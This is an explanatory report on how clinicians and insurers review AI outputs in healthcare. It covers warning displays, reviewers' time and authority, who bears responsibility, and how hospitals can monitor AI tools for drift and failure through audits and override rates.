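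In daily use, citations might be more persuasive than they were in this study. The researchers hid the titles of the guidelines and the textbook, so participants judged only the words of each passage. A physician who sees the name of a respected guideline might read the passage less closely.

### Warnings, and what happens when they are wrong

A display can also flag the outputs that reviewers should doubt. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up to the trial in which physicians trained in AI did much worse when given flawed advice. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

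The design had two parts, a notice of how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical tests and a traffic light with a numerical rating for each recommendation. To set the light, the researchers had three language models rate their confidence in the recommendation and averaged the ratings. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, which had produced the recommendations. According to Lahore University of Management Sciences, which registered the trial, red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange that it was above that but below 100%, and green that it was 100%. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% would average 85% and produce a red light.

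Physicians who saw the notice and the light scored 7.6 points higher in diagnostic reasoning than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier trial, flawed advice lowered scores by 14.0 points, so the warnings may have recovered about half of that loss, though the two trials used different models and different physicians. The 7.6-point gain is an average over sound and flawed recommendations. If it came entirely from the three flawed cases, the gain in each of those was about 15 points. Physicians saw both cues together, so we can't tell from this trial whether the notice added anything to the effect of the light.

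The planted errors may have been easier for the light to flag than a model's own mistakes would be. Someone had altered the recommendations, so GPT-5.1 was rating text it probably would not have written. A model may well be confident in its own mistakes, and other models that learned from similar material may share them. The light could then turn green on the errors a reviewer most needs to catch.

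A warning can be wrong by appearing on good advice or by failing to appear on bad advice. Suppose a physician reviews 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and catches half of the errors without any light. With the light, she looks harder at the reds and catches 70% of the errors among them, but relaxes elsewhere and catches only 30%. The number of errors she catches then depends on how many of them turn the light red:

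| Errors with a red light | Caught among the reds | Caught among the others | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No light in use | – | – | 25 of 50 |
| 40 of 50 | 28 | 3 | 31 of 50 |
| 20 of 50 | 14 | 9 | 23 of 50 |

On these invented figures, a light that flags fewer than half of the errors leaves patients worse off than no light. In the prescribing experiment, students checked less when the software failed to flag a dangerous drug, which gives some support to the assumption that people relax when no warning appears.

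False warnings cause harm more slowly. If the light also turned red on 10% of the 950 correct recommendations, the physician would see 95 false warnings alongside the 40 true ones. She might reject some good advice at first, and later ignore red lights because most of them are wrong. A trial with six cases is too short to show this. Before adding such a light, a hospital should test it on errors its own AI tool has made and count how many the light marks green or orange.

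### Better judgement or more trust?

Much research on explanations has measured how much people trust AI, which is easier to measure than whether that trust is justified. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a systematic review, covered seven studies of medical imaging. Four found that explanations were associated with higher perceived trust, two found little or no effect, and one was inconclusive. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, clinicians rated a tool as less trustworthy when they saw its performance figures than when they saw a standard clinical score. An accuracy notice like the one in Qazi's trial might therefore make people more cautious about a tool in general, but it is the same for every case and can't show which output is wrong.

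Showing a model's reasoning gives reviewers more evidence for judging its output, because they can recognise some kinds of bad reasoning. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports 50 cases in which physicians rejected a model's reasoning because it was circular or contained invented facts. In 49 of these cases, the physicians did not rank the model's final output first. They still trusted some wrong outputs and distrusted some right ones, as one would expect if good reasoning sometimes accompanies a wrong answer.

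The displays in this field compare as follows:

| Display | When the advice is right | When the advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer answers first | May gain less from a good AI | Little protection in the studies with wrong advice |
| Box on the image, compared with a typical example | More accurate and faster | No clear difference |
| Heatmap, compared with none | Accuracy stayed high | Followed about half as often, by six readers |
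| Step-by-step reasoning | Best overall accuracy, partly because the AI's answers were better | Some evidence of more appropriate reliance |
| Citation that seems supportive | Accepted more often | Also accepted more often |
| Accuracy notice and traffic light | Average gain of 7.6 points over right and wrong advice | Same average, and dependent on the light's own accuracy |

Heatmaps and step-by-step reasoning seem most likely to improve reviewers' judgement, but neither has yet been shown to do so in a study that used naturally occurring errors and gave every group the same AI answers. The traffic light can direct attention to the right cases if its ratings are accurate. Boxes and supportive-looking citations seem mainly to make people more likely to agree with the AI, which is useful when it is right but dangerous when it is wrong.

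A display is most likely to help a reviewer catch errors if it gives her evidence she can judge without relying on the AI's conclusion. When the head CT tool marks a bright spot, the software could show the same part of the brain on the patient's previous scan, so she can see whether the spot is new. When the tool marks nothing, the software could remind her to check the places where the tool is known to miss bleeds, such as along the inner surface of the skull. A department could test both ideas on old scans with confirmed diagnoses, and keep them only if radiologists caught more errors without rejecting many more correct outputs.

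## How much time and authority does a reviewer need?

A reviewer needs enough time to use even a good display. Suppose a clinic's AI tool drafts 200 replies a day to patients' messages. A nurse needs three minutes to check each draft properly, because she has to read the patient's message, open the record and compare the draft with both. Checking all 200 would take ten hours. If the clinic gives her four hours a day, she can properly check 80.

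The table shows the clinic's options if ten of the 200 drafts contain a serious error and she catches 80% of the errors in drafts she checks properly. The number of drafts with errors and the catch rate are invented.

| What the clinic does | Checking time | Serious errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Adds staff and checks all 200 drafts | 10 hours | 8 of 10 |
| Has the tool draft only 80 replies | 4 hours, plus the time to write 120 replies by hand | About 3 of 4 |
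| Checks 80 drafts at random, sends the rest unread | 4 hours | About 3 of 10 |
| Checks the 80 riskiest drafts, which contain 8 of the errors, and sends the rest unread | 4 hours | About 6 of 10 |
| Signs all 200 unread | A few minutes | None |

If a clinic makes no choice, the nurse will probably spread her four hours over all 200 drafts and give each one 72 seconds.

Some doctors have even less time. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*, a 2024 paper, reports that primary care physicians typically spend an hour and a half a day on about 150 inbox messages, an average of 36 seconds each. Spending three minutes on each message would take seven and a half hours, though many may need only a glance.

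### Replies to patients

In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors check such drafts. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the simulation, in which 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies. Four drafts contained significant errors. One misspelt a drug name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

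In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed AI-generated drafts that contained four errors in total. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and only one corrected all four. On average, they missed 66.6% of the drafts with errors. Afterwards, 90% said the drafts were trustworthy and 75% said they were safe to use.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least 20% must have edited the draft but left the error in. A clinic that counts edited drafts as carefully reviewed would therefore include some that still contain errors.

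The simulation had no group that wrote replies without AI, so it can't show how many of these mistakes physicians would have made on their own. Some might have overlooked the blood clot anyway, but they are unlikely to have all misspelt the same drug. The miss rate is also imprecise because it is based on only 20 physicians and four errors. It would probably be higher in daily use, because errors should be rarer there than four in 18 drafts.

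The ketoacidosis draft also shows a danger of checking only some drafts. A draft about a stomach bug looks routine, so a rule that sorts drafts by their content would probably send it out unread. The clinic would have to sort by the patient's message and record instead. A message about a vomiting, very thirsty child would then go to a clinician regardless of what was in the draft.

Proper checking can also use up the time the tool was supposed to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. The researchers concluded that physicians may spend longer editing AI replies than writing their own. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In real-world pilots, clinicians used few of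 the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they used. Time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

### Visit notes

Ambient AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinician's note. The clinician who checks the draft was in the room, so she has an advantage over a nurse checking a message from a stranger. She can recognise an invented statement from memory, but to notice an omission she has to recall what the note should have contained.

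Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the resulting 565 notes. Many of the failures concerned allergies and medication. Two of the products also recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but couldn't, and the note still contained an examination section that described the rash.

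The 31.3% depends heavily on what counts as a failure. In a sample of the notes, the share with a failure ranged from 28% to 97% under different standards. Fox works for the technology company Composo, and AI models did most of the checking, under instructions to reject any finding they could reasonably dispute. Two clinicians who checked different samples of the verified findings upheld 32 of 33, so the errors seem to be real even if their total is uncertain. The scribes also had no access to patient records, which might have kept them from inventing identities and dates. Excluding those errors, the rate was 24.8%.

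*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) examined AI drafts of notes from real visits before any clinician had corrected them. In a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts for errors. They reported omissions in 18% and invented content in 11.5%. In 19 drafts (5.3%), they found an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. At that rate, a physician who drafts 20 notes a day with the scribe would encounter about one such error a day.

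The physicians rated notes from their own visits, so the figures leave out any error they failed to notice. They volunteered for the pilot and knew they were looking for errors, which probably made them more careful than usual.

Most clinicians edit the drafts, but data on their edits don't show whether they catch the errors. Among 960 notes in the Davis pilot, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. Some of the untouched notes probably needed no changes, since physicians had no concerns about 68% of the notes they rated. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026), only 4 of 207 clinicians accepted drafts almost unchanged throughout.

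Many edits concern clinical facts. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that, in 200 encounters, clinicians most often edited orders (40.0%), symptoms (30.3%) and prescriptions (27.3%), and seldom changed the style (7.2%). *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* found that they edit the assessment and plan most intensively. That is a sensible use of limited time, but a clinician who goes straight to the plan could easily miss an invented examination earlier in the note.

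In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, 44% of the 141 users said they found errors in 10% to 30% of their AI-written documentation. While 41% said they corrected nearly all of it, 16% said they corrected a tenth or less.

*From authoring to editing* points out that relying on review assumes clinicians are competent to check notes and do check them. It adds that published studies have measured neither. A hospital could measure both by comparing a sample of signed notes with recordings of the visits, if patients agreed, to see how many of the draft's errors remained after signing.

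There is some evidence that checking can remove errors from notes. *For the record*, a review of the technology, reports that it reduced the share of speech-recognition notes with significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a doctor who dictates a note has composed it herself, so she knows what it should contain. The review also reports that editing each AI draft took an average of 4.5 minutes in a simulation. At that rate, a general practitioner with 25 patients a day would spend nearly two hours a day editing.

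### Insurance claims

Insurers' reviewers face the largest volumes. In *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, Knight reports that American health insurers process more than 5 billion claims a year, and that an AI system at a large plan may produce thousands of recommendations a day. Knight describes reviewers who concentrate on the complex cases, look for irregularities in the others and approve them as a batch. The system then records a name and a time. CureIS Healthcare, a vendor to health plans, produced the article, which gives no data on how common this practice is.

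The best-known evidence of rapid approval concerns an older kind of software. At the insurer Cigna, a system called PxDx flagged claims in which the treatment did not match an accepted diagnosis, and doctors signed the refusals in batches. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* that, according to internal documents, the doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

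At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. At three minutes each, they would take 15,000 hours, or two months' work for about 45 full-time doctors.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and said PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings. It later said the system uses simple sorting rather than AI, and does not deny anyone care because it reviews claims after treatment. Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case continue without deciding whether the refusals were wrong.

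Some refusals may have needed no medical judgement, for example if a clinic had entered the wrong code, but in those cases the doctor's signature added nothing to the computer's check. When a case did need judgement, 1.2 seconds was too short to open the patient's file. Arizona now requires individual review, but an insurer could still assign one medical director far more cases than she can read.

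### What authority means in practice

Reviewers need permission to act on what they find, as well as enough time. In November 2023, the health news site STAT reported that a UnitedHealth subsidiary had told employees to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted, and that employees who missed the target risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. An employee who said that a patient needed another week would have put her job at some risk.

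UnitedHealth said that the tool is a guide and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. A lawsuit filed in Minnesota that month alleges that the company used the algorithm in place of doctors' judgement. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let the breach of contract claims proceed.

Liability rules can also discourage overrides. *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward* describes a Shenzhen hospital's policy that makes clinicians liable for any harm that results from overriding a correct AI recommendation. If the AI and the clinician are both wrong, the hospital holds a shared liability review that includes the developer. This gives an unsure clinician a reason to agree with the AI, since she may share the blame if they are both wrong but bears it alone if she wrongly overrides. A fairer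 rule would judge both overrides and acceptances by whether the clinician had good reasons at the time.

Reviewers also need access to the source data. A nurse checking a draft reply needs the patient's record next to it, and an insurer's physician needs the full file and a way to reach the treating doctor. Knight argues that claims reviewers should also see the facts and rules behind a recommendation and any uncertainty the system detected.

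A reviewer sometimes needs to pass a case on. A nurse who suspects a drug interaction but can't judge it needs a named pharmacist or physician who will answer the same day. The software should hold the draft until they answer. If it sends drafts automatically after an hour, this one could go out before anyone has resolved her doubt.

A reviewer may also discover a fault that affects more than one case. If the nurse finds another patient's test results in a draft, the tool may be mixing up records, and the next reviewer may not notice. She should be able to pause the tool immediately for the whole clinic, with someone senior on call to decide when it can restart. If the pause proves unnecessary, staff will have spent some hours writing replies by hand, which is reasonable if the alternative is sending patients the wrong results while waiting for a committee to meet.

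Productivity targets can undermine careful review. A target of 50 drafts an hour leaves 72 seconds for each. If accepting a draft takes one click and correcting it takes three minutes, a nurse who catches more errors will fall further behind, and her manager may think she is slow. The clinic could instead test reviewers at several speeds on drafts with known errors, find the speed at which they start to miss many more errors, and set the pace below that. It could also leave overrides and escalations out of the hourly count so that reviewers aren't penalized for making them.

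The case for these powers is based more on reasoning than on experiments. Researchers have tested a related question, whether telling physicians who is responsible changes how they handle AI advice.

### A trial of responsibility

*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, July 2026) reports a randomised trial of licensed physicians in China. The analysis included 96 physicians, 24 in each of four groups, after excluding nine who failed attention checks. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases adapted from the national licensing examination. For each case, physicians gave a diagnosis and their confidence in it, then saw a diagnosis and reasoning from GPT-5.2. They could revise their diagnosis if it differed from GPT-5.2's.

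The groups differed in what they read about responsibility, in a statement before the cases and a prompt during each case. One group read that physicians bear full responsibility, and another read that physicians and the AI's developers share it equally. In the "dynamic" group, reminders of responsibility appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed. The control group received no statement or prompts about responsibility.

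| Responsibility | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic | 71.7% | 0.040 |

The dynamic group was 12.5 percentage points more accurate than the control group (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7), or slightly more than one extra correct diagnosis in ten. Full responsibility made almost no difference to accuracy, though a moderate effect in either direction is possible (95% confidence interval −8.9 to 9.8). The equal group's lower accuracy could be due to chance, but its members' confidence matched their accuracy significantly less well than in the control group.

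Liu and Wu suggest that the dynamic prompts made physicians check more carefully when it mattered. They did not report results separately for right and wrong AI advice, so the trial can't confirm this. The dynamic group agreed with the AI and changed its diagnoses more often than the control group, which alone could have raised its score if GPT-5.2 was usually right. But the equal group also agreed and changed more often, and it did worse. So the dynamic group may have been better at choosing when to change, or the small groups may have differed by chance.

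There are other reasons for caution. The physicians knew what they had read about responsibility, and nobody was liable for the patients, who were fictional. Liu and Wu recorded their plan in advance on a general research platform but entered the trial in a clinical registry only afterwards. They also warn that physicians might learn to ignore the prompts over time.

The result for full responsibility may be the most useful one for hospitals. Many vendors and hospitals remind clinicians that the final decision is theirs, but in this trial such a reminder did not make physicians noticeably more accurate, so a hospital shouldn't count it as a safeguard.

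### Whom do people blame?

Surveys and experiments give different impressions of whom people hold responsible. *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry* reports a survey in Romania on who is responsible for an incorrect AI-assisted diagnosis. Respondents could name more than one party, and 77.4% named the clinician, 49.5% the AI's developer and 28.3% the institution.

In 2026, Jungmin Choi, Yeun Joon Kim and colleagues published two experiments, with 299 and 602 participants, on how people judge hospitals after adverse events. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare’s AI problem isn’t technology, it’s trust* defines these as injuries caused by medical care rather than by the patient's disease. The University of Cambridge's Institute of Metabolic Science reports that people were more likely to hold the hospital responsible, file complaints and consider legal action if AI had been involved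 than if only a human physician had.

Participants assigned less responsibility to the hospital only when the physician had actively worked with the AI's output, for example by interpreting and validating it, and not when she had simply relied on it. A hospital that keeps a physician in the process mainly to protect its reputation may therefore get little protection if the public learns that she signed 200 drafts in an hour.

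The Romanian survey and these experiments can both be right, because people in the survey named the responsible parties, while the experiments compared reactions only to hospitals, under different arrangements. Neither measured what a court would decide, and what people say about whether they would complain or sue may not predict what they would do after a real injury.

### Is it fair to hold a hurried reviewer liable?

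Patients want someone to answer for the decision. In focus groups for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one patient said, "There has to be a physician behind it." The physicians agreed that they remain responsible, but objected that they don't control how the AI works. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* finds that people often confuse a clinician's duty to review AI output with legal liability, and that the duties of hospitals and vendors are also poorly defined.

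There is a serious argument for holding the reviewer liable. The patient and the reviewer's colleagues take her signature to mean that a professional has checked the output, and they act on it. If she faces no consequences for signing output she hasn't checked, she has less reason to refuse. A hospital could also use an exemption for busy reviewers to justify not reducing their workload.

But liability can only improve care if the reviewer could have acted differently. The nurse can't fit ten hours of checking into four, however much she fears a lawsuit. If she spends longer on each draft, patients at the end of the queue wait longer for their replies, and if she refuses to sign, she may lose her job. Under the AMA's principle that accountability should follow authority and control, the clinic would be accountable, because it chose the tool, the volume and the staffing.

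It is fair to judge a reviewer by what a competent person could have done with the same time, information and powers. If the nurse had three minutes and the record open but sent the draft about the blood clot unread, the failure is largely hers. The clinic is largely at fault if she had 72 seconds and no access to the record. The insurer's doctor who signs refusals in batches is a harder case. She may have no control over the volume, but she knows that she hasn't read the files. She bears some responsibility for signing anyway, particularly if she could have refused to sign or reported the problem, but the insurer bears more because it designed the process.

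A court or hospital applying this test after an injury would need to know the conditions under which the reviewer worked. Knight recommends that insurers preserve the exact data, rules and recommendation behind each decision. Insurers and hospitals could also record how many cases were waiting, which documents the reviewer could open, how long she had the case on her screen and whether she had asked for help. These records could support her defence or show that she never looked at the case.

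## Who notices when the AI system itself starts to fail?

Every AI tool makes some errors, so a radiologist who corrects one false mark on a head CT learns little about whether the tool is getting worse. The same mark could appear whether the tool is as accurate as when the hospital bought it or now makes twice as many errors.

An AI system's accuracy can change in several ways. Drift is a change in accuracy over time caused by changes in patients, equipment, practice or software. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* points out that a model can behave differently even if nobody has modified it. A hospital may begin to treat older patients, who have more calcium in the brain, or replace a scanner. An update is more abrupt, because the vendor can install a new version overnight that makes different mistakes. A faulty input gives an unchanged model the wrong data, for example if a laboratory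 starts to report a result in new units while the software still assumes the old ones.

### A tool that got worse during the experiment

Schlicker and colleagues tested whether people notice such a failure in their heart-sound experiment. They ran it in 2023 and 2024 and published it in November 2026. They call their 48 participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Another 19 were residents, and 11 were more experienced. Each participant classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. For each recording, they received a recommendation from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers told participants beforehand that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited the recommendations by hand so that 90% were right in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth. In the fourth block, the researchers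 also paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

| | First block | Last block |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommendations that were right | 90% | 0% |
| Participants' final answers that were right | 81.5% | 58.3% |
| Confidence in their answers, from 1 to 5 | 3.39 | 3.04 |
| Trust in the system, from 1 to 5 | 3.40 | 3.03 |

Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned on their own that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed the decline. Some of those 18 may have said so only because the question suggested it, and the study had no comparison group using a consistently reliable system to check this against. Average trust was still just above the midpoint of the scale in the block where every recommendation was wrong.

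Half the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half classified the recording first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Schlicker and colleagues expected answering first, a form of cognitive forcing, to help. But in the last block, the participants who answered first were right 52.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the others. Individual scores varied widely, so the gap in that block could be due to chance, but the results show no sign of a benefit.

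Among the participants who answered first, unaided performance did not decline significantly over the four blocks, so tiredness and harder recordings don't explain the fall in accuracy. Their confidence in their own first answers still fell significantly by the third block, whereas trust in the AI had fallen significantly only by the fourth.

That reaction is understandable. Suppose a physician is right on 80% of recordings unaided, and her errors are unrelated to the AI's. She would disagree with the AI on about three of the first ten recordings and eight of the last ten. Her own errors or the AI's could explain the increase, and she has just read that the AI is 96% accurate. Schlicker and colleagues describe no feedback during the task that would have shown her which was right.

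The experiment has several limits. Nearly half the participants reported no professional experience, and only 11% came from cardiology. Experience made no difference to the results, but with so few experienced physicians, the researchers could easily have missed an effect. Participants had no patient in front of them and no vital signs to consult. In the last block, the researchers changed both the recommendations and the displays, so it is unclear which change had more effect. The system's accuracy also collapsed within 40 recordings, whereas a real system would more often decline slowly or intermittently, which is probably harder to notice. However, a physician who had used a real system for years would know better what to expect from it.

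### Why one clinician can't count the errors

Even a perfectly attentive clinician sees too few cases to recognise most declines. Suppose a tool's error rate doubles from 4% to 8%. A clinician with 20 cases a week would see an average of 0.8 errors a week before the change and 1.6 after it. By chance, she would see two or more errors in 19% of weeks before the change, and none in 19% of weeks after it.

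She would need about 240 cases, or 12 weeks of work, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that the error rate had doubled, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm. She would also have to know the old error rate, learn the right answer in every case and keep a written count.

A hospital with 2,000 cases a week would go from 80 errors a week to 160. At the old rate, the weekly number would fall between about 63 and 97 in 19 weeks out of 20, so anyone who knew about all the errors would easily notice a rise to 160 within a week. But if 100 clinicians each handle 20 of the cases, the average number of errors each one sees rises only from 0.8 to 1.6 a week, which is too little evidence for any one of them to tell that the error rate has changed.

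Even partial reporting would help. If clinicians reported one error in ten to a central office, the office would receive about 8 reports a week before the change and 16 after it. Someone who kept count would probably notice the increase within a few weeks. But reports include only the errors that clinicians recognise, so if reviewers become less vigilant, reports can fall while errors rise.

### What a monitoring team does

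Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to detect malfunctions, because they can use software to track changes across many patients. The simplest measures to track do not require anyone to know the right diagnosis. For example, a monitoring team can check each day how many scans the head CT tool flags, how old the patients are and how often a data field is empty.

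Suppose the share of flagged scans rises from 8% to 13% in March. An icy week with many falls could explain it, so the team has to investigate. A statistician finds that the rise is too large to be chance and comes almost entirely from one of the hospital's three scanners. A software specialist discovers that a technician changed that scanner's image settings on 3 March. A radiologist compares scans from before and after that date and confirms that the tool now marks ordinary calcium as blood. Someone trained in incident investigation then traces the patients scanned since 3 March, checks whether any were treated unnecessarily, and finds out why nobody told the people responsible for the AI tool about the change.

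The team needs all of these skills. Without the statistician, it might spend weeks investigating random variation, and without the radiologist, it could not tell whether the extra flags were wrong. *AI system implementation issues and risk mitigation*, a guide from the Agency for Clinical Innovation in New South Wales, Australia, recommends specifying the roles of clinical, informatics, vendor, procurement, financial and legal staff in deploying and monitoring a tool. Hospitals in England must already appoint a clinical safety officer, who would be a natural choice to lead the work, but few clinicians have all the statistical and software skills it requires.

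### What an audit can prove

Counting flags can reveal a change, but to learn whether the tool's outputs are right, the team has to check them against a better source. It can take a random sample of scans and compare the tool's answers with the diagnosis after later tests, or with the reading of a second radiologist who hasn't seen the tool's output. The clinician in the earlier example needed 240 cases to detect a doubling from 4% to 8%. The team would need the same number, so an audit of 100 cases a week would take between two and three weeks to detect it.

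A tool may still make errors regularly even if an audit finds none. If it were wrong in 1% of cases, a random sample of 300 would have about a 5% chance of containing no errors (0.99³⁰⁰). Finding no errors in 300 cases therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1%. At a rate just under 1%, the tool would still make almost 20 errors a week in a hospital with 2,000 weekly cases.

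The limit of 1% also applies only to the average over all patients. If 5% of head CTs show a bleed, a sample of 300 contains about 15 bleeds. A tool that found all 15 could still be missing up to 18% of bleeds in the long run. To check for missed bleeds, the team should add scans with bleeds that doctors have already confirmed. It should also include enough scans from any group it is worried about. Thirty error-free scans of young adults, for example, would show only that the error rate for that group is below about 10%.

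For AI-written text, the team has to decide what to count as an error. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* suggests that hospitals measure consequential errors in dictated and AI-scribed notes, along with the total time staff spend on documentation and review. For summaries of patients' records, it recommends checking whether they are faithful to their sources and whether they leave out high-risk information. A clinician has to make most of these judgements, because omitting a penicillin allergy matters far more than misspelling a street name.

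Systems that hold long conversations with patients produce too much text for anyone to read in full. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on 350,000 AI coaching conversations held between therapy sessions, warns that ad hoc review by clinicians will probably miss important kinds of failure, and that reviewing every message would exhaust reviewers and cause errors. It advises therapists to ask how a company selects conversations for review and what the company changes as a result. It also mentions growing agreement between automated and human evaluation as one sign of progress. This agreement is a reliable sign only if clinicians rate the conversations before they see the automated result, since otherwise they may have begun to defer to it.

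### Why override rates mislead

Hospitals can often obtain override rates, the share of outputs that reviewers reject or change, from their software without any extra work. A stable rate seems reassuring, but it depends on the reviewers as much as on the tool. In this invented example, the tool's errors double while its reviewers become less careful:

| Per 1,000 outputs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
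| Wrong outputs | 40 | 80 |
| Wrong outputs that reviewers override | 30 | 32 |
| Correct outputs that reviewers override | 20 | 18 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Errors that reach patients' records | 10 | 48 |

The override rate can also rise when the tool has not changed. Suppose a tool flags 90% of scans with a bleed and 5% of scans without one. The share of scans with a bleed then falls from 10% to 5%, perhaps because the hospital has begun to scan patients with milder injuries. As a result, false alarms rise from 33% to 51% of flags, and radiologists who correctly reject every false alarm will override about half of the flags instead of a third.

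A sudden jump in the override rate is still worth investigating. In the last block of the heart-sound experiment, every recommendation was wrong and only two answers were possible, so every correct answer was an override, and the override rate was 58.3%. The published figures imply a rate of 9% to 29% in the first block. Anyone adding up the participants' overrides would have seen a large increase, even though seven out of eight participants did not mention a problem until asked.

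To interpret the rate, the team needs to examine samples of both overridden and accepted outputs. In the invented example, 100 accepted outputs would contain about one error before the change and five after it. The accepted outputs matter more because nobody has yet caught the errors in them.

### Test cases, updates and stop rules

Cases with known answers can test either the software or its reviewers. To test the software, the team could run the same 500 old scans through the head CT tool every month. If nobody has changed the tool, its answers should stay the same, so different answers would reveal an unannounced update or a faulty installation. (A language model may need several runs, because its wording can vary each time.) This test can't detect drift caused by new patients or a new scanner, because the old scans include neither.

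The team could test the reviewers by planting old scans with known AI errors in their ordinary queue. The planted cases must never enter a real patient's record, and staff should know that the programme exists, though not which cases belong to it. This proposal is based on reasoning, and a hospital would have to find out whether reviewers learn to recognise the planted cases. In *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024) described the evidence on specific methods of monitoring clinical AI as "sparse and heterogeneous".

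After an update, the team should compare the two versions' errors on these scans case by case. If the old and new versions are each wrong on 25 of the 500 scans but share only five of those errors, their accuracy is the same, but the new version makes 20 mistakes that reviewers have not learned to expect. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends renewed validation after any material update, a plan for returning to the previous version, and a record of which version produced each clinically relevant output. Without that record, a team that discovers a faulty version can't tell which patients it affected. The hospital's contract also needs to require notice of updates, because a vendor that runs the model on its own servers could otherwise change it without telling the hospital.

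*Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) proposes silent deployment as an early step, in which software runs on live cases but nobody acts on its output. It does not treat success at this stage as enough to justify clinical use. Once the software is in use, the hospital would monitor drift, repeated overrides, safety events and version changes, with predefined triggers for suspending the tool or validating it again. The proposal is untested, but setting the triggers in advance makes sense because a department that has come to depend on a tool will be tempted to wait for more data before acting.

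Sensitive triggers also produce false alarms. A weekly check with a 5% risk of a false alarm would produce two or three a year for each tool, or about 23 a year in a hospital with nine tools. If the team makes the triggers less sensitive, it will have fewer false alarms but take longer to detect a real failure. It could reasonably accept more false alarms for a tool that looks for bleeds than for one that schedules appointments.

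### How many hospitals monitor their AI?

In 2024, 79% of US hospitals that used predictive AI said they evaluated or monitored it after introducing it, according to *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a US government report on a national survey. Predictive AI here means software that sorts patients into groups or gives them risk scores. Only 58% said they evaluated or monitored all or most of their models, and 18% said they did not know.

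The 79% probably overstates how many hospitals could detect a decline. The question covered "evaluation or monitoring", so a hospital could say yes after a single check in the first month. The respondent was typically the chief information officer, and nobody verified the answers. Only about half of the hospitals responded. Chang and colleagues weighted the results to allow for this, but weighting can't correct the bias if better-organised hospitals were more likely to reply. Nearly a fifth of respondents did not know the answer, even though the survey asked for the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology.

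In 74% of hospitals, more than one group was accountable for evaluating predictive AI. Two-thirds named a dedicated committee or task force and 60% named department leaders, but only 41% named IT staff, who would often be the first to know about an update or a broken data feed. Several groups can bring the mix of skills that monitoring needs, but each may assume that another is watching. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) uses the term "accountability vacuum" for gaps in how organisations assign and carry out such responsibilities, and proposes a framework that specifies who monitors a system and who investigates incidents.

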